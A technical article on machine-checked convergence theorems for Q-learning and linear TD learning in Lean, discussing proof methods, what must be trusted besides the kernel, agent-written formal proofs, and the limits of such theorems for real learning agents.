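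- **Random fluctuation.** Hold the estimate fixed at its value at the anchor. Each update in the block then differs from its expected value given the past up to the anchor. This difference has mean zero by construction and adds up to order $\beta_m$, so it is noise of the first kind.
- **Movement of the estimate.** The estimate actually changes during the block, by an amount of order $\beta_m$. This alters the total update by order $\beta_m^2$.
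- **Memory of the starting state.** The expected update $k$ steps after the anchor differs from the stationary average by an amount that shrinks geometrically in $k$. In the repaired example, the factors $0.65, 0.65^2, \dots$ add up to less than 2. The total bias of the block is therefore at most a constant times one ordinary step size $\alpha_{t_m}$, however many updates the block has.

The last two count as noise of the second kind if $\alpha_{t_m}$ is at most a constant times $\beta_m^2$. This holds for the block above, since 0.00063 is much smaller than $0.126^2 \approx 0.016$.

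This requirement also explains the bound of 2/3. With anchors near $m^k$, the squares of the $\beta_m$ have a finite sum if $k(1-\nu) < 1/2$, and the bias is small enough if $k(2-\nu) \ge 2$. The blocks therefore must grow neither too fast nor too slowly, and some $k$ meets both conditions only when $\nu > 2/3$. For $\nu = 0.8$, any $k$ with $1.67 \le k < 2.5$ works, but for $\nu = 0.6$, $k$ would have to be at least 1.43 and also below 1.25.

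At $\nu = 1$ the square numbers work again, with $\beta_m$ close to $2/m$, so the method also covers the step sizes $1/(t+2)$, which the Lean theorem excludes. Zhang expects this case to be straightforward to add.

The idea of blocks goes back to a proof in a 1996 book by Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis, in which all blocks have roughly the same total step size $T$. They assume that the constant term in a linear update is zero and say that this only simplifies the presentation. Qian and colleagues disagree, because with a constant term each block leaves an extra term of order $T^2$. The sum of these terms over infinitely many blocks is infinite, so the supermartingale theorem no longer applies. Qian and colleagues therefore let the $\beta_m$ shrink.

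The theorem for the convenient process shows that the estimates at the anchors converge. Between anchors, the estimate moves by at most a constant times $\beta_m(1 + \text{current error})$. The proof of this bound uses a discrete version of Gronwall's inequality, which bounds quantities that grow in proportion to their own size. Since $\beta_m$ tends to zero, the whole sequence converges.

### One identity in a thousand lines

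The hardest part to formalize was a step that a human reader would hardly notice. To bound the bias, Zhang needs the expected update given everything up to the anchor. Let $G(w,y) = F(w,y) - w$, and let $P_Y$ be the transition matrix of the chain of samples. Then

$$\mathbb E\big[G(w_{t_m}, Y_{t+1}) \mid \mathcal F_{t_m}\big] = \sum_y P_Y^{\,t+1-t_m}(Y_{t_m}, y)\; G(w_{t_m}, y).$$

The history up to the anchor determines $w_{t_m}$ and $Y_{t_m}$, so the expected update is an average over the possible later samples, weighted by their probabilities. Proving this equation takes about 1,000 lines of Lean, a tenth of the project.

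One reason is that Mathlib, like the Coq library, defines conditional expectation through its integrals over events, so Zhang had to verify every condition of that definition for the right-hand side. The other reason is that Marion's construction of the measure on runs allows each step to depend on the entire history, so Zhang had to go into its details and simplify them for a Markov chain.

Other projects have also had difficulty with conditional expectation. *FoML*, a Lean library on how well trained models generalize to new data, uses a proof chosen to avoid it. *ProofLoom* builds a library for stochastic optimization with a separate layer of lemmas that connect its proofs to Mathlib, and the first example of such a lemma is about identifying a conditional expectation.

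### Differential equations and the missing step sizes

The usual way to prove these theorems on paper is to compare the estimates with the differential equation

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = f(w) - w.$$

When the step sizes are small, many updates approximate a short stretch of a solution to a differential equation. If all solutions approach $w_*$, one can show that the estimates do too. Zhang decided against this method in November 2025 because Mathlib had very few results on differential equations and control theory, and the project would have had to add them first. The supermartingale method needs only sums, inequalities and conditional expectations.

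This approach restricts the range of step sizes, leaving out $\nu$ between 1/2 and 2/3. Zhang saw two options for that range, extending the work of Qian and colleagues or returning to differential equations. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, have since found a pen-and-paper proof that needs neither anchors nor differential equations.

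They add up the future bias in advance. Let $H_w(y)$ be the sum, over all later steps, of the amounts by which the expected update differs from its stationary average when the chain starts from the sample $y$. Mixing makes this sum finite. It satisfies the Poisson equation

$$H_w(y) - (P_Y H_w)(y) = F(w,y) - f(w),$$

where $(P_Y H_w)(y)$ is the expected value of $H_w$ one step after $y$. The noise at time $n$ is therefore $H_w(Y_n) - (P_Y H_w)(Y_n)$, which one can rewrite as

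$$\big[H_w(Y_{n+1}) - (P_Y H_w)(Y_n)\big] + \big[H_w(Y_n) - H_w(Y_{n+1})\big].$$

The first bracket has mean zero given the past. The second nearly cancels when summed over many steps, because each $H_w(Y_{n+1})$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Liu and colleagues build this cancellation into the Lyapunov function and apply a supermartingale theorem at every step instead of only at the anchors.

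Both paper proofs also show that the squared error falls faster than $t^{-\zeta}$ for the values of $\zeta$ in the table, but the Lean theorems give no convergence rate.

| Exponent $\nu$ of the step size | Lean theorem | Qian and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2, up to 2/3 | Not covered | Not covered | $\zeta < 2\nu - 1$ |
| Between 2/3 and 1 | Convergence | $\zeta < 1.5\nu - 1$ | $\zeta < 2\nu - 1$ |
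| 1 | Not covered | Convergence, but no power of $t$ | $\zeta < \min(1,\, 2(1-\kappa)\,c)$ for step sizes $c/(t+1)$ |

For $\nu = 0.9$, the exponents can come close to 0.35 and 0.8 respectively. At $\nu = 1$, they also depend on the contraction factor. With $\kappa \approx 0.986$, as in the repaired example, and step sizes $1/(t+1)$, Liu and colleagues guarantee only exponents below 0.029. The bound of 2/3 thus comes from the proof method, not from Q-learning itself. For finite irreducible and aperiodic chains, a suitable $H_w$ always exists, and Zhang's library already contains the mixing result that implies the sum converges, so a Lean version of the newer proof looks feasible.

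### Extensions, expected and completed

Zhang expects several further results to be straightforward:

- rates for the mean squared error, which for independent samples follow by taking expectations in the inequality for $\phi$;
- almost sure rates, once someone has formalized a version of the Robbins-Siegmund theorem that includes a rate;
- bounds on the probability of large errors, which first require Hoeffding's lemma in Lean;
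- gradient TD methods, variants of linear TD designed to remain stable when the data come from another policy, provided that they don't use eligibility traces, which are running sums of past features.

Emphatic TD, another method for learning from a different policy's data, would be much harder. Its trace can take infinitely many values, so the chain of samples is no longer finite unless one truncates the trace.

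The hardest cases are those in which the agent changes its behaviour as it learns. They include Q-learning with a changing behaviour policy, policy gradient methods, and SARSA, which learns the action values of the policy the agent is currently following. In all of these, the transition probabilities of the chain depend on the current estimates. For Q-learning, half of the argument already exists on paper, because the drift still shrinks the largest error when the behaviour policy depends on $q$. The mixing argument fails because it relies on powers of one fixed transition matrix. Zhang expects these cases to require major changes to the framework.

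None of these extensions appears in the code so far. *RL Theory in Lean*, Zhang's overview of the repository, lists convergence theorems only for Q-learning and linear TD, each with independent samples and with samples from one run. Reservoir's *RL-Theory* (2026), the project's entry in the index of Lean packages, shows a single release, from 21 August 2026. Zhang's wording has also become more cautious. The preprint said the framework "can be easily extended" to convergence rates, whereas the journal abstract says it "can potentially be extended". Qian and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both mention that Zhang has formally verified the core of the anchor method, but that verification covers convergence, and their own theorems on rates have not been machine-checked.

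Work on the harder algorithms has begun elsewhere. Yang's *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos* examines a convergence theorem for actor-critic learning that neuroscientists often cite. The theorem as usually retold is false because it omits the assumption that the estimates stay bounded, without which learning can diverge. Yang formalizes a corrected version in Lean 4. Twelve of its theorems have complete proofs, and two rely on stochastic approximation results that Yang takes as axioms.

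## What must be trusted besides the proof checker

An engineer who installs a policy because a verified program returned it assumes that the proof assistant is sound, that the theorem means what the engineer thinks it means, that the program does what the theorem describes, and that the MDP resembles the real system. The unverified parts that the guarantee depends on are called the trusted computing base.

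### Kernels and axioms

Most of a proof assistant lies outside its kernel. Kohlen and colleagues explain that bugs in Isabelle's large body of automation cannot produce a false theorem, because the kernel rejects flawed proofs. Coq and Lean have the same design. Faulty logic could undermine a convergence theorem only if the proof contained an invalid step that the kernel accepted, which is unlikely to happen by accident in a proof about contractions. Lean also has independent checkers, which would have to accept the invalid proof too.

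The kernel takes some axioms as given. The Coq proof of Dvoretzky's theorem by Vajjha and colleagues uses the following, besides Coq's axioms for the real numbers:

- functional extensionality, which CertRL also uses;
- propositional extensionality, which makes two statements equal if each implies the other;
- definite description, which provides an object with a given property if exactly one exists;
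- indefinite description, which does the same if at least one exists.

Lean's three standard axioms are propositional extensionality, a choice axiom and a rule about equivalence classes. All three hold if one reads types as ordinary mathematical sets, so a contradiction among them would be a problem for most of mathematics as well as for reinforcement learning.

Axioms that users add are a more practical risk. Lean lets a user declare any statement as an axiom, and it accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof, with a warning. Yang's work on actor-critic learning openly takes two results on stochastic approximation as axioms. If either were false as written, a user could prove any statement from it in Lean, including Yang's theorems. Both Lean and Coq have a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader can check for added axioms in seconds.

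### Two faults that a kernel would accept

No such command exists for the meaning of a definition. Here are two invented examples of what can go wrong.

Suppose someone formalizes Q-learning in Lean and wants to require that the step sizes have an infinite sum. They write that the sum exceeds every bound `B`:

```
∀ B : ℝ, B < ∑' n, α n
```

In Mathlib, however, the expression on the right is always a real number, set to 0 by convention if the series diverges. No real number exceeds every real number, so no step sizes satisfy this hypothesis, and the theorem applies to no learning process. The kernel would accept equally short proofs that the estimates converge to $q^*$ and that they converge to zero. Zhang avoids the problem by requiring that the partial sums tend to infinity.

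The second fault concerns the optimum. Suppose a formalization mistakenly represents a deterministic stationary policy as a single action instead of one action per state, and so defines

$$V^*(s) = \max_a V_a(s),$$

where $V_a$ is the value of taking action $a$ in every state. To see the effect, give state B of the original two-state example two actions. "Stay" earns 2 and keeps the agent in B, while "go" earns nothing and returns it to A. The best policy goes in A and stays in B, with values 16.36 and 20. The faulty definition leaves this policy out. Always staying is worth 10 and 20, always going is worth nothing, and the "optimal" value of A is therefore 10.

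One could still prove in this formalization that a single policy attains $V^*$ in every state, because the policy of always staying does. That theorem is true and has the same wording as the textbook theorem. CertRL also takes its optimum over a restricted class, the stationary deterministic policies, but Vajjha and colleagues state this restriction, and the Isabelle proofs show that it doesn't change the optimal value of any state in a finite MDP.

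### Testing the definitions

One way to test the definitions is to apply them to an example. CertRL includes a grid world in which a turtle moves on a 5-by-5 board. The turtle chooses a direction but moves the opposite way with probability 1/4. It earns 1 for a star and 2 for the green square, where the game ends, and loses 10 on a red square. Vajjha and colleagues define the board, rewards and transitions in Coq and prove that they form an MDP as CertRL defines it. This shows that the definition can be satisfied, and that all of CertRL's theorems about MDPs apply to the turtle.

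Such an example tests only the conditions it has to meet. The first fault above is in the step sizes, so a grid world would not reveal it. To find it, one would have to try a schedule such as $1/(n+1)$, which would fail at `B = 0` because Lean gives the divergent sum the value 0.

The example also has to be one the theorem is meant to cover. The hypotheses in Chevallier's printed version of Dvoretzky's theorem rule out noise, so it would pass a test with a noiseless process but fail on the running average.

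Even a good example won't reveal the second fault unless someone also works out the correct answer. A more general test is to characterize the same object in two ways and prove that the characterizations agree. If $V^*$ is the optimum, the Bellman optimality operator must leave it unchanged. The faulty definition gives $V^* = (10, 20)$, which the operator maps to $(13.5, 20)$, so nobody could complete that proof.

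Vajjha and colleagues prove such agreements at a lower level. They define the Borel sets, the standard collection of events on the real line, once from half-open intervals and once from open sets. They also define the σ-algebra generated by a collection of sets in two ways, as the smallest one containing the collection and as everything that can be built from it by taking complements and countable unions. They did this because some proofs are easier with one definition than with the other. But the proofs of equivalence are also evidence that the definitions are right, because two different definitions are unlikely to contain the same mistake. The Isabelle proof that a policy has the same value whether one averages over runs or sums average rewards provides the same kind of evidence for MDPs.

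The remaining remedy is to read the definitions carefully, without relying on their names. In Mathlib, `IsMarkovKernel` only means that the probabilities of moving out of each state add up to 1. Zhang warns that it has nothing to do with the Markov property. In Zhang's definition of a Markov chain, that property comes from another line, which makes the transition probabilities depend only on the current state. To understand the Q-learning theorem, a reader has to trace `optimal_q`, `markov_samples` and the iterates back to their definitions in the same way. The reader doesn't have to do this for the proofs, which make up most of the 10,000 lines.

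### From a theorem to running code

The Q-learning theorem is about a sequence of tables of real numbers. It does not cover a separately written Python program, even one that implements the same formula. Lean also cannot produce a program from Zhang's linear TD update, which is marked `noncomputable`.

CertRL's convergence theorems concern exact real numbers and an infinite limit. Vajjha and colleagues leave efficient matrix code to future work. They say it would require only a proof that the matrix operations agree with CertRL's way of chaining random steps.

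A programmer may well implement the Q-learning formula from Zhang's paper correctly and still have a program that the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose the program stores its table in single precision and uses the step size $1/(t+2)^{0.8}$. Neighbouring single-precision numbers between 8 and 16 are about $10^{-6}$ apart. After about 80 million updates, even a target that differs by 1 from an estimate in this range moves it by less than half that gap, so rounding returns the old value. The estimate then stops changing, whereas the estimates in the theorem are real numbers and continue to converge.

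Published algorithms and established tools have also had faults. Kohlen and colleagues mention that the pseudocode of a method for computing reachability probabilities has an omission, which shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models. They also found that the hand-written interval iteration for expected rewards in the model checker mcsta diverges on some inputs.

The Isabelle projects that produce programs leave a much smaller gap, but they do not close it.

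| Development | What the theorem covers | What one still trusts to get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vajjha and colleagues, *CertRL* | Planning with exact real numbers | All the code |
| Zhang | Learning with exact real numbers | All the code |
| Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, table-based planners | Functions on arrays and exact fractions | Isabelle's code generator, the Standard ML compiler and its arithmetic library, the input parser, the hardware |
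| Kohlen and colleagues | An LLVM program with floating-point numbers | The formal model of LLVM, the LLVM compiler, the rest of mcsta, the hardware |

The last row does not list sepref, the tool that writes the LLVM program, because sepref also produces a proof that the kernel checks.

The LLVM compiler still has to optimize that program and turn it into machine code. If it computed a constant in advance by rounding to nearest instead of up, an upper bound could end up too low. The processor must also follow the floating-point standard. Intel's original Pentium, for example, returned wrong results for some divisions.

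A correct answer about the MDP can still be wrong for the real system. In the original two-state example, "go" succeeds with probability 0.5 and is the better action. If the true probability is 0.1, going is worth 9.47 and staying is worth 10. A verified planner given 0.5 will still return "go", and no proof about the planner can reveal that the input is wrong.

### Proofs written by agents

Until recently, writing the proofs took most of the work. Zhang spent three months on the Lean development and in November 2025 doubted that language models could have done it alone, mainly because they often hallucinated and were mostly good at proving statements that someone had already written in Lean. Zhang thought they could not translate theorems into Lean reliably or design a framework that others could extend. Even Gauss, an agent that had formalized the strong prime number theorem, started from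 milestones people had reached and followed an 83-page plan written by people.

Ten months later, in September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents wrote in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, about 1,300 times as many as Zhang's development. The agents wrote definitions as well as proofs, and a researcher gave only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

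*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. Their proof was one-seventh as long. This run is weaker evidence about translation, because the agents received 60 statements to prove, the definitions behind them and 47 lemmas with proofs.

The formalization of the classification of finite simple groups was larger still. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the result has about 43.1 million lines.

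Smaller projects no longer need a company's resources. Anthropic reports that agents on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Zhang's project would probably not be too large today for such agents or for a system like *ProofLoom*.

### What people still have to read

*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports a proof with 2.05 million declarations. Nobody can read all of them, but most do not need a human reader. If an agent misdefines a concept that appears only inside the proof, the proof may become harder or fail, but the kernel will not accept a false final theorem because of it. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on the final statement and the definitions it uses. Intermediate results need the same attention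 only if somebody wants to rely on them separately.

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is quick to review because it is one line about whole numbers, and Mathlib already contained it. Anthropic used a program called a comparator to confirm that the agents had proved that same statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no `sorry`. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups takes longer to review because it refers to sixteen families of groups of Lie type and 26 exceptional groups.

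Convergence theorems for reinforcement learning also have long statements, which depend on definitions of the process, the measure on runs, the algorithm and the optimum. A comparator could confirm that a new proof establishes the same theorem as Zhang's, but someone must first judge whether Zhang's statement is the right one.

Automation also removes an informal safeguard. A person who spends months on a convergence proof has a good chance of noticing a hypothesis that makes it trivial, though Chevallier's case shows that this is not certain. An impossible hypothesis allows a very short proof, and nothing requires an automated prover that stops when the kernel accepts its work to flag the hypothesis.

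FormaTheoria, a system from a team led by Tsinghua University, formalized four theorems leading to the classification directly from the published literature. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (Han, 2026) lists faithfulness to the source texts among the four main difficulties the team had to address. The system reviews its translations independently and passes doubtful cases to people.

When proofs take little effort to produce, the other remedies become easier too. Agents can try to derive a contradiction from a theorem's hypotheses, or prove that the formal definition of $V^*$ gives 16.36 for state A, and a reviewer can ask for many such checks. The reviewer still has to choose the examples, know what the answers should be, and decide whether the theorem describes the algorithm that someone intends to run.

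## What the theorems establish about a learning agent

Zhang's theorem for Q-learning is the strongest machine-checked result a company could cite when advertising that its agent learns the optimal policy. Under the theorem's hypotheses, a table of action values converges to $q^*$ with probability 1 on one continuing run. The advertisement is fair only if the agent meets those hypotheses and customers understand "learns" to mean convergence in the limit.

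### A finite, unchanging and visible environment

The theorem requires finitely many states, which every computer has, but it also requires the agent to update every entry of its table again and again. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists the fine-tuning of language models among recent uses of reinforcement learning. If the state is the text so far and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ states with 100 tokens. The theorem holds for a table of that size, but no run could fill in more than a negligible part of it.

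The transition probabilities and rewards must also never change, because the agent adapts more slowly as its steps shrink. Suppose the step size is $1/(t+2)^{0.8}$ and the agent updates an entry at every step towards a constant target. If the target then changes after 100 updates, the agent needs about 31 more to halve the new error, compared with about 44,500 if it changes after a million. Practitioners often keep the step size constant so that the agent can adapt, but then the estimates keep fluctuating and the theorem doesn't apply.

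The agent must see the state. In the repaired two-state example, where B leads back to A with probability 0.1, suppose the agent cannot tell A from B. Its table then has one entry for each action, "stay" and "go". An agent that chooses each action by a coin toss spends 2/7 of its time in A and 5/7 in B, so "stay" earns 1.71 on average and "go" earns 1.43. Both actions lead to the same observation, so the rest of the target is the same for both, and the entries settle at 17.14 for "stay" and 16.86 for "go". The table therefore ranks "stay" higher, even though "go" is the best action in A and as good as any other in B. Always choosing "go" would be optimal, and the agent could do that without seeing the state. The table ranks the actions wrongly because the benefit of "go" is that the agent ends up in B, and the table has no separate entry for B.

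Finally, the theorem takes the reward as given, so the convergence proof is equally valid whether or not the reward is the one the designers intended. Suppose a faulty sensor reports 2 in state B when the designers would have assigned 1. The agent still learns to "go". Under the intended reward, that policy is worth 7.03 from A, while always staying is worth 10.

### Exploration without end

At every point in the run, the behaviour policy must be able to get from any state-action pair to any other. This rules out irreversible events. The theorem doesn't cover a robot that can fall down a staircase and break, because no action would then lead back to the earlier states.

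A trap is a set of states that an agent cannot leave. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a 2020 paper on much more general environments, notes that agents designed for processes without traps fall into them in environments that have them. The paper argues that the problem extends to any asymptotically optimal agent, meaning one whose behaviour eventually becomes as good as possible in every environment of a given class. To be sure of reaching that point, the agent has to keep trying things it has not tried, including the ones that destroy it.

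*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that an agent in a trap meets the definition trivially, because all its remaining actions are equally bad and therefore all optimal. State B in the original two-state example is also a trap, but a good one for the agent.

In a simulator, the designer can restart the agent after every crash, which makes all states reachable again. But if the restart counts as an ordinary transition, the agent learns the values of a world in which a crash leads to a fresh start. The designer then has to add a penalty large enough to make crashing unattractive.

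Endless exploration has a drawback even without traps. A fixed behaviour policy that takes a harmful action once in every thousand steps will keep taking it at that rate after the estimates have become accurate.

### How long convergence can take

The smallest possible MDP has one state and one action. Let the reward be 0 and $\gamma = 0.99$, so the correct value is 0. There is no noise and nothing to explore. The target of each update is $0.99\,q$, so an update with step size $\alpha$ gives

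$$(1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha \cdot 0.99\,q = (1 - 0.01\,\alpha)\,q.$$

With step size $1/k$ at the $k$-th update, $n$ updates multiply the starting error by

$$\prod_{k=1}^{n}\Big(1-\frac{0.01}{k}\Big) \approx \exp\Big(-0.01\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac1k\Big) \approx n^{-0.01}.$$

The error halves when $n^{0.01}$ reaches 2, which requires $n$ to be about $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$. A computer that makes a billion updates per second would need tens of trillions of years.

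The step size $1/k$ works well for a running average because its targets don't depend on the estimate. Here each target contains 99% of the current error, so even a step size of 1 would remove only 1% of it.

Now use the step size $1/(t+2)^{0.7}$, starting at $t = 0$. After $n$ updates the exponent is about

$$-0.01\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}(t+2)^{-0.7} \approx -\frac{0.01}{0.3}\,\big(n^{0.3} - 2^{0.3}\big).$$

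The error has halved when this equals $-\ln 2 \approx -0.693$. That requires $n^{0.3} \approx 22$, so $n$ is about 30,000.

| Step size | Updates needed to halve the error | Covered by the Lean theorem for one run |
|---|---|---|
| $1/n$ | About $10^{30}$ | No |
| $1/(t+2)^{0.99}$ | About $10^{23}$ | Yes |
| $1/(t+2)^{0.7}$ | About 30,000 | Yes |
| $1/(1+0.01\,n)$ | 100 | No |

The two schedules in the middle have the same guarantee in Lean, although one is useless in practice. The last schedule multiplies the error by $(1+0.01(n-1))/(1+0.01n)$ at the $n$-th update. Most factors cancel, so $1/(1+0.01n)$ of the initial error remains after $n$ updates.

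The pattern extends beyond this small example. *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) proves that Q-learning's convergence time grows exponentially in $1/(1-\gamma)$ with steps of $1/t$, but only polynomially with steps of $1/t^\omega$ for $\omega$ between 1/2 and 1. *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (2020) shows that with steps of $1/n$ the mean squared error falls no faster than $n^{-2(1-\gamma)}$, which is $n^{-0.02}$ for $\gamma = 0.99$, and remedies this by dividing the step size by $1-\gamma$. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) uses the schedule $1/(1+(1-\gamma)k)$, as in the last row, and obtains a polynomial bound.

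### Bounds for a finite number of samples

A finite-sample bound gives a number of updates after which the error is small with high probability. Chen and colleagues give one for a version of Q-learning that has a simulator. In each round, the algorithm draws one next state for every state-action pair and updates the whole table. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then up to constants and logarithms

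$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds are enough to bring every entry within $\varepsilon$ of $q^*$ with high probability. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is $10^8$ rounds, on a scale where values can reach 100.

Chen and colleagues also show that the fourth power comes from Q-learning itself rather than from a weakness in the proof. They present an MDP with four states and two actions on which Q-learning needs about that many rounds to get the mean squared error below $\varepsilon^2$, with either constant steps or steps like those in the last row of the table. They suggest that the cause is the maximum in the target. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and the updates pass the excess on to other entries. With a single action there is no maximum, and the third power is enough for TD learning. It is also enough for a method that first estimates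 the transition probabilities and then plans with them. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the third and fourth powers differ by a factor of 100.

These bounds concern the estimates. Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* that an analysis with a fixed behaviour policy gives no guarantee about performance during learning. For agents that act on their current estimates, they bound the regret, which is the total shortfall from optimal behaviour over $N$ steps.

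For an agent that prefers actions with higher estimates and gradually reduces its randomness, the regret bound can become almost proportional to $N$ when the best and second-best actions are close in value. An agent that also tries random actions at a slowly falling rate has regret of at most about $N^{9/10}$. Its average shortfall per step is then at most about $N^{-1/10}$, so halving this bound takes about 1,000 times as many steps. Algorithms designed to overrate rarely tried actions have regret of about $\sqrt N$, so halving the corresponding per-step bound takes about four times as many steps.

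All of these bounds were proved on paper, and there appears to be no machine-checked finite-sample bound for Q-learning. Machine-checked bounds of this kind do exist in neighbouring fields, including the bandit proofs by Faber and those in the library Lean Machine Learning. For supervised learning, *Lean Formalization of Generalization Bounds via Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral* estimates the test error from a finite training sample. Proof assistants can therefore express such statements, but nobody seems to have proved one yet for agents whose actions change the state.

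### When the greedy policy becomes optimal

A customer cares about actions more than about values, and the right action can emerge long before the values are accurate. For a state $s$ with at least one suboptimal action, let the action gap $\Delta(s)$ be the difference between $V^*(s)$ and the value of the best suboptimal action. Suppose every entry for $s$ is within less than $\Delta(s)/2$ of its correct value. Then for an optimal action $a^*$ and any suboptimal action $a$,

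$$q(s,a^*) > q^*(s,a^*) - \tfrac12\Delta(s) \ge q^*(s,a) + \tfrac12\Delta(s) > q(s,a).$$

The greedy policy therefore picks an optimal action in $s$. In state A of the original two-state example the gap is $16.36 - 15.73 \approx 0.64$, so errors below 0.32 are enough. In the repaired example, to which the Lean theorem applies, the gap is 0.41 and the errors must be below 0.20.

A finite MDP has finitely many gaps, so the smallest is positive. Combined with the convergence theorem, this yields a corollary about behaviour, which is the theorem's closest result to the advertised claim: with probability 1, the greedy policy is optimal from some time onward.

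Nobody can observe when that time arrives, though, because it differs from run to run and computing it requires $q^*$ and the rest of the run. A long period without changes in the greedy policy doesn't prove that it has arrived. In the repaired example, "go" is the better action in A as long as it succeeds with probability above 0.21. Any finite record of successes and failures could come from a process where that probability is 0.5, as in the real one, or from a process where it is 0.2 and "stay" is better. In the real process, the first ten attempts include at most two successes about 5% of the time, and such a record is more typical of a process in which "stay" is better.

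If the gap were known, a finite-sample bound would at least give a time after which the greedy policy is very probably optimal. For the repaired example, the formula of Chen and colleagues gives about a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The formula has to hold for the hardest MDPs, so a process with two states probably needs far fewer rounds.

The agent in the theorem also never uses what it learns. It follows its fixed behaviour policy forever and never switches to the greedy policy. In the repaired example, the coin-tossing agent's behaviour is worth 13.13 from A both on the first day and after the estimates have converged, although the optimum is 14.06. Someone has to stop the training and install the greedy policy, and the theorem provides no rule for choosing when. It also does not bound how badly the greedy policy may perform if training stops too early.

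### When the values are only approximate

In Zhang's theorem, linear TD learning converges to the TD fixed point $w_*$. A classical bound limits how far the estimates $Xw_*$ can be from the true values $V_\pi$.

Let $\Pi v$ be the weighted sum of features closest to $v$ in the norm $\|\cdot\|_D$, which weights each state by how often the agent visits it. The equation $Aw_* + b = 0$ is the same as

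$$X^\top D\,\big(T_\pi X w_* - X w_*\big) = 0,$$

which means that $Xw_* = \Pi\,T_\pi X w_*$. In other words, applying the Bellman operator and then returning to the nearest weighted sum of features leaves the estimates unchanged. Since $V_\pi = T_\pi V_\pi$, the theorem of Pythagoras gives

$$\|V_\pi - Xw_*\|_D^2 = \|V_\pi - \Pi V_\pi\|_D^2 + \|\Pi T_\pi V_\pi - \Pi T_\pi X w_*\|_D^2.$$

The projection $\Pi$ never increases distances and $T_\pi$ shrinks them by at least the factor $\gamma$, so the last term is at most $\gamma^2\|V_\pi - Xw_*\|_D^2$. Hence

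$$\|V_\pi - Xw_*\|_D \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\;\|V_\pi - \Pi V_\pi\|_D.$$

In the repaired example with one feature, equal to 1 in A and 2 in B, the best weight gives an error of 2.18 in this norm, and the TD fixed point has an error of 2.89. The bound is 5.00. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound's factor rises from 2.29 to 7.09.

The bound has two weaknesses. If the features are poor, the right-hand side is large and the bound guarantees little. It also averages over states, weighted by how often the agent visits them, so errors in rare states count for little, even though those states are often the ones that matter for safety. In the example, the estimate for A is off by 6.2, but A has a weight of only one sixth because the agent is seldom there.

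The bound needs data from the policy whose values the agent estimates. Suppose instead that the agent in A chooses "go" only one time in ten but wants the values of always going. It can correct for this by ignoring "stay" and multiplying each update after "go" by ten. In B the two actions have the same effect, so no correction is needed. The agent now spends 2/3 of its time in A instead of 1/6. After "go" in A, the average next feature is 1.5, so an update there changes the weight $w$ on average by $\alpha(0.9 \cdot 1.5 - 1)\,w = 0.35\,\alpha w$. Updates in B have an average effect of $\alpha(4 - 0.58\,w)$. Weighted by the time spent in each state, the average change is

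$$\alpha\,\big(\tfrac23 \cdot 0.35\,w + \tfrac13\,(4 - 0.58\,w)\big) = \alpha\,(1.33 + 0.04\,w).$$

If the weight followed this average, it would grow without limit from any starting point above −33.3, although no true value exceeds 17.2. Poor features do not cause this growth. If all rewards were 0, a weight of 0 would give exactly the right values, but a weight that started anywhere else would still move away from 0. The weights also diverge in Leemon Baird's well-known 1995 example, which has only zero rewards and features that can represent the true values exactly.

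Q-learning also learns about a policy other than the one it follows, and for decades researchers cited such examples as a reason to expect trouble from linear Q-learning. *Linear $Q$-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$* (2025), by Liu, Xie and Zhang, proves that the weights approach a bounded set in mean square and stay there, for an agent that sometimes acts at random and otherwise tends to choose actions with high estimates. The divergence example above doesn't contradict this, because its behaviour policy is fixed, while in the 2025 theorem the policy changes with the estimates. The theorem rules out weights growing without bound, but it does not show that the weights converge or that the estimates inside the bounded set are good.

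Much less is known about neural networks. The 2025 paper notes that existing analyses change the algorithm and that some also need strong assumptions. No one has proved that the unmodified algorithm's weights stay bounded, that they converge, or that the resulting policy is near the optimum.

Vajjha and colleagues suggested that combining their library with a Lean proof by Daniel Selsam and colleagues might lead to a formal proof for deep reinforcement learning. The Lean proof shows that certain randomly sampled gradients are correct on average. That alone does not guarantee convergence. In the divergence example, the agent computes every update correctly, and the updates still lead away from the answer.

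### Optimal is not the same as safe

An optimal policy maximizes expected discounted reward, even when that causes harm. Suppose every attempt to "go" in the repaired example damages something, and the designers subtract a penalty from the reward for each attempt. "Go" remains optimal for any penalty below 1.37. With a penalty of 1, the agent therefore converges, as the theorem states, to a policy that does damage at every opportunity.

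Formally constrained reinforcement learning handles safety separately. A shield is a program that stands between the learner and the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two arrangements. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or lets it choose freely and replaces unsafe choices.

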